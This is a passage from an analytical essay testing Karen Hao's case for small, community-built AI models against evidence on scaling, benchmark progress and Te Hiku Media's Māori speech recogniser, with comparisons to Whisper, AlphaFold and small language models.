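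DeepSeek did this partly by activating so few parameters for each token and partly by storing many numbers at lower precision so that each calculation took less computing power. American export controls had restricted the chips it could buy, which gave it a strong reason to economise. This is good evidence for Hao's complaint that richer companies had too little incentive to do the same, but it doesn't show that a small model would have been enough.

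### Results since the book

Progress since May 2025 has been much faster than most people expected. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, and the best model at the time scored 8% on the full set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. Claude used tools, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but tools alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

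Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of exceptionally difficult mathematics problems, by September 2026. Todd was more bullish than most forecasters and had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

AI has also solved problems that nobody had solved before. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). A system that only rearranged fragments of existing text could hardly have done this.

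The same models can still fail at things most people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 simple questions based on ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every slightly altered version of a question. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models longer to reason helped much less with those than with text.

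Misreading one simple chart in seven matters for AGI as OpenAI defines it, because an employee who did so would not last long in many jobs, however good they were at geometry. The questions were chosen to trip models up, so the failure rate in ordinary work is probably lower. The results largely refute the idea that scaled models cannot do difficult intellectual work, but they are much less conclusive about whether the models can replace most workers.

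### How much of this came from scale

Hao's best reply is that better methods deserve the credit. In a September 2025 TechCrunch interview, *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, she said that researchers could also make progress by improving algorithms so that they need less data and compute.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead research at the AI company Cohere, gives this view its strongest technical support. Her 2025 paper *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the link between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain, and that smaller models now often beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B from 2023.

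The example is less striking when the models are compared by compute. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters, but its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion. By the same formula as before, Falcon took only about five times the compute, and better data and methods had to make up that smaller gap. Much of the small model's success came from training on more text instead of adding parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended.

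Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the contributions of compute and better methods more systematically in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much compute it took each year to reach a given level of error. Methods improved very fast, halving the compute required about every eight months. The researchers still attributed 60% to 95% of the overall gain in performance to greater compute, because companies increased their spending on it even faster.

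That division assumes that a better method reduces compute by the same proportion at any size. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed the main innovations of the period from modern networks to see how much each had contributed. At small scale, those innovations reduced compute by less than a factor of ten, whereas the earlier estimates implied a total reduction of about 22,000-fold.

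Most of the difference came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, from modest in small models to enormous in large ones. At least for compute, the transformer therefore seems to be an important exception to the Baidu group's finding that better designs do not change how fast error falls.

This complicates both sides' arguments. OpenAI could not have achieved these gains by enlarging the networks of 2012, and Hao cannot assume that the past decade's methods would have improved small models nearly as much. Scale and methods multiplied each other's effects, so any percentage split of the credit between them is partly arbitrary.

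These studies cover training up to 2023, and the main advance since then has been in reasoning. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, let it write out long chains of reasoning, and adjust its parameters to favour the chains that reach the right answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5, then the company's largest model, answered 36.7% of the questions in a hard American school mathematics competition, up from 9.3% for its predecessor GPT-4o. o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained to reason, scored 87.3%.

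For mathematics, then, a change of method did far more than a larger model. But reasoning has an appetite for compute as well. When OpenAI presented its first reasoning model in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it showed accuracy rising steadily both with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. Developers also start from a model that has already learned from trillions of words, and small reasoning models often learn from the output of larger ones. (OpenAI has not disclosed whether o3-mini did.)

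The leading companies no longer publish the size or training compute of their models, so it is impossible to say exactly how far scale explains the results of 2026. Scale was probably necessary for most of them, but not enough on its own for any. That contradicts Hao's suggestion that the industry could have had the same abilities without the large models, but it supports her narrower point that companies could have reached a given level of performance with fewer resources by putting more effort into efficiency.

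### Hao's later replies

Hao's recent statements mostly leave these results aside. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* (2026), a holiday special that repeated a July 2025 interview in July 2026, she says that the concept of AGI is not "scientifically grounded". Because the interview was a year old, she was not responding to anything that happened in between. Her point has some merit, since researchers still disagree about what AGI means and a vague goal is convenient for a company that wants to keep raising money. But a model can solve a famous problem in geometry whether or not anyone has defined general intelligence.

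In her most recent interview, *How the imperial myth of AI’s inevitability fuels resource extraction*, published in The Caravan in August 2026, Hao told Mahale that "the only way to develop decolonial AI systems is to be local". This claim shifts the argument to who should control AI, and no benchmark score can refute it. But the success of large models makes it harder to act on, since a community that relied only on local systems might have to give up abilities those systems can't match.

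## The small, community-built models that Hao prefers, 2018 to 2026

Hao wants developers to start with a problem that a particular group of people needs solved and build a model for that problem alone. In an interview for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, she asked for smaller, more specialised models, with more participation from the people who will use them. She also argued that countries other than the United States and China should stop trying to copy Silicon Valley. In the interview with Mahale, she similarly called for local systems. In the book's epilogue, as Dessewffy quotes her, she rejects the idea that AI can benefit people broadly only through the "complete capitulation of our privacy, our agency, and our worth".

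Her other proposals concern the whole industry. She wants funding for research that companies do not control, independent tests of their models, and public disclosure of training data. She also wants stronger labour protection for data workers and for artists and writers whose work companies used to train the models.

Most of these reforms would work with models of any size. In an article based on an interview with Hao, Brodsky presents the language model BLOOM as a careful alternative because its developers documented every source of training data. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. Developers can therefore be open about the data behind a large model, so the argument for small models requires separate evidence.

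### How Te Hiku Media built a Māori speech recogniser

Hao's main example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand. About 71,000 people, or 1.5% of the country's population, speak Māori fluently, according to *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the station's staff. Since the 1990s the station has broadcast interviews with elders who grew up speaking the language at home.

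In 2013 the elders agreed that these recordings should go online, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Transcripts would make them more useful to learners, but The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that typing up thousands of hours by hand was slow and expensive. With money from a New Zealand fund for Māori digital technology, Te Hiku set out to automate the work.

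A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the correct text, and very few existed in Māori. The station, Te Hiku, first invited elders to come in and read phrases aloud, then appealed to the public. Early on, Keoni Mahelona, now Te Hiku's chief technology officer, told the Northern Advocate that the appeal had brought in one hour of speech and that a good model would need about 200. In 2018 the station offered $5,000 to the community group that recorded the most. Dance troupes and canoe-racing teams joined in, and one teacher read 4,000 phrases, according to the blog post *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022). Within ten days Te Hiku had 310 hours.

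Contributors kept ownership of their recordings, and Te Hiku promised to act as *kaitiaki*, or guardian. It wrote that promise into a Kaitiakitanga licence, which allows only uses that benefit Māori. About 2,500 people took part, few enough for the station to ask each for consent.

Te Hiku trained its first model with DeepSpeech, free software that Mozilla had based on a design Baidu published in 2014.

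### What the accuracy figures mean

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

If a program transcribing a 100-word passage gets five words wrong, leaves out two and adds one, its word error rate is 8%, which developers often present as 92% accuracy. Because added words count as errors, a very bad transcript can have an error rate above 100%.

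Te Hiku's DeepSpeech model had a word error rate of 14%, according to a talk abstract from the University of Cambridge. This matches the figure Hao uses in her own talks, where she says 310 hours of audio were enough for 86% accuracy. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *We need to talk about the gigantism of artificial intelligence* reports that she adds that a rocket and a bicycle are both means of transport, and that sometimes a bicycle is enough.

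But Te Hiku later built a better speech recognition model with far more data. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, while the word error rate fell from 27% to 10% on the station's own test. That test uses natural conversation and is probably harder than the one behind the 14% figure. Te Hiku also switched to a newer network design, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from data alone. Still, its progress looks a good deal like scaling, though on a community organization's budget.

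Te Hiku trained a bilingual Māori and English model from scratch on a small budget, using Nvidia's free software and eight of its A100 chips in what Mahelona called a "derelict, rundown" building. The model has 120 million parameters, according to Duncan and colleagues. Nvidia puts its accuracy at 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes the two languages.

The best evidence for community control comes from a model that Te Hiku held back. Many northern speakers pronounce "wh" as "h", and earlier versions had correctly written *whakamua* ("forward") when they said "hakamua". A new version had a lower word error rate but sometimes wrote *haka mua*, which makes no sense. The station's language experts refused to release it, whereas a company that looked only at the average error rate would probably have done so. Engineers suspected that 930 extra hours of English had caused the problem, and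 fixed it by adding about 90 hours of regional Māori speech and more than 500 hours of artificially mixed speech.

Te Hiku now offers an online transcription service, Kaituhi. It has also developed tools that correct learners' pronunciation and read text aloud, according to RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names*. Native Hawaiians and Mohawk people in Canada have begun similar projects.

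### Specialised models against Whisper

OpenAI released its own speech recogniser, Whisper, in September 2022. It was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori (Chandran, 2023, *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*). Te Hiku's staff responded with a post whose title calls Whisper "another case study in Colonisation". They also tried fine-tuning Whisper, or training it further on new data. According to a summary by Best of AI, this made it much more accurate in Māori, but Te Hiku said that, for ethical reasons, it would not deploy such a model.

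In *BuzzASR*, Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Whisper separately for each of 102 languages. The table compares their better model for each language with Whisper large-v3, the version they started from, and with Omnilingual, a larger multilingual system from Meta.

| Word error rate, % | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper fine-tuned on one language | Omnilingual 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Māori | 40.1 | 19.7 | 22.4 |
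| Hausa | 89.2 | 18.5 | 27.5 |
| Amharic | 154.0 | 26.1 | 30.5 |
| Swahili | 58.0 | 18.3 | 17.0 |
| Zulu | 136.1 | 41.4 | 29.5 |
| Luo | 92.7 | 77.5 | 32.0 |
| English | 8.6 | 9.7 | 13.6 |

Fine-tuning halved Whisper's errors in Māori and cut them by about four fifths in Hausa and Amharic, but made its English slightly worse. *Whispering in Amharic* (2025) also reports large gains from fine-tuning, and attributes the original model's weakness in Amharic to the dominance of languages with more training data. The larger Omnilingual model still did better than fine-tuned Whisper in three of the five African languages shown, and also in Māori when errors were counted by character instead of by word.

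These results support specialised models more than small ones. Each fine-tuned model has the same 1.55 billion parameters as Whisper large-v3 and starts from what that model had already learned. That is why about ten hours of new speech could be enough for some languages, while Te Hiku needed hundreds to train a model from scratch. Anyone who objects to how OpenAI gathered the audio for Whisper has the same reason to object to models derived from it.

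The advantage may also shrink as general models improve. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on fifty languages and then tested on separate recordings in four of them. Most kept the bulk of their gains, but four models that already performed well in those languages did worse than before fine-tuning. Hao argues in a passage reprinted by the Whiting Foundation that large language models speed up the loss of languages, because only a few languages have enough online material to train them. For speech, at least, this shortage is becoming less of a barrier, since Omnilingual covers more than 1,600 languages.

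The Māori figures need particular caution because they rely on FLEURS, a public test made from translated Wikipedia sentences. Duncan and colleagues found grammatical mistakes in its Māori and only four speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation. As Te Hiku's model got better at transcribing native speakers, it got worse on FLEURS. Te Hiku keeps its own test private to protect the community's data, so outsiders cannot compare its model's 10% with the newer systems. The table therefore doesn't show whether Te Hiku's model is still the best for Māori. An average across languages can also hide poor results in a minority language. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026), the best version of Whisper had a word error rate of 12.1% on interviews in four languages including Māori, but some versions handled the non-English passages badly.

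### Small models in other fields

In her 2025 TechCrunch interview, Hao also praised AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It is probably her strongest example of what a narrow model can achieve. The second version essentially solved the problem for many single proteins in 2020. It has about 93 million parameters, fewer than Te Hiku's model. DeepMind trained it from scratch in about 11 days, mainly on some 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in the laboratory and shared in a public database. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

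AlphaFold shows that a model's size sometimes doesn't matter, but few problems come with decades of carefully checked answers to train on. It also came from one of the world's richest AI laboratories, and no community controlled it.

Small language models have a more mixed record. For *Goldfish* (2026), Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained a separate model from scratch for each of 350 languages, each with at most 125 million parameters and a gigabyte of training text. In many languages, these models predicted ordinary text better than multilingual models dozens of times their size. The large models were still better at reasoning, which people want from a chatbot.

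*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by Nvidia researchers, makes a commercial case for small models. An AI agent carries out a task by calling a language model repeatedly, and many of those calls are routine, such as putting a request into a fixed format. The paper argues that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters can handle such calls at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of a large one. It estimates that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. These estimates were judgements, and nobody had tested the replacements.

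In their method, a company first runs its agent on a large model, records what the agent does, and uses the records to fine-tune small models for the most common jobs. It keeps using the large model for difficult ones. This could save a lot of electricity, which Hao would welcome, but it makes the small models a product of scaling. A model with 10 billion parameters now counts as small, though it is more than six times the size of GPT-2.

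### Whether small models could replace large ones

A collection of narrow models cannot do everything a general assistant can. Te Hiku's speech recogniser can transcribe an elder's story but cannot answer a question about it, and AlphaFold cannot write a program or prove a theorem. For each narrow model, someone has to foresee the use, gather the data and pay for the work. General-purpose models can also handle the many small requests that would never justify building a separate model.

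Hao can reply that many important needs are easy to foresee. She told the AI Now Institute about Climate Change AI, a nonprofit that has catalogued uses for AI such as balancing electricity grids and cutting buildings' energy use. An operator forecasting tomorrow's wind power doesn't need a general model's other abilities, such as writing poetry. Hao is right about jobs like these, and using a general model for them would often waste money.

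Her answer works less well when a community wants the general tool in its own language. A University of Waikato report examines whether researchers could build Māori language models under Māori control. Its list of training text includes about 30% of Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, translated with Google Translate. Stanford researchers had generated Alpaca with an OpenAI model. There is too little written Māori to train a capable chatbot from scratch, so even a project meant to be independent of these companies relies on their tools.

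Dessewffy accepts that alternatives can exist and asks "under what conditions they could become relevant counterweights". He says Hao addresses this question only indirectly. He thinks independent research will stay marginal as long as it cannot compete with scale, and that most people treat AI as a convenience and have little interest in its politics.

Te Hiku's history suggests some of the conditions such models need. The station had a large archive, decades of trust, public money and free software from richer organisations, any of which can run out. Mozilla wound down DeepSpeech in 2021, but by then Te Hiku could turn to Nvidia. Te Taka Keegan, who leads a separate project to recreate one Māori woman's voice, wants her tribes to be its guardians. However, he relies on a local company's gift of hosting and computing power for one year, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns Big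 Tech's values* (2026).

Governments could make such projects less fragile by paying for shared computing and for the people who collect and check the data. This funding would give more communities a real choice about particular tools and some bargaining power when a company asks for their recordings. It would do little to reduce OpenAI's power over general-purpose AI, because a speech recogniser is not a substitute for ChatGPT for most ChatGPT users.
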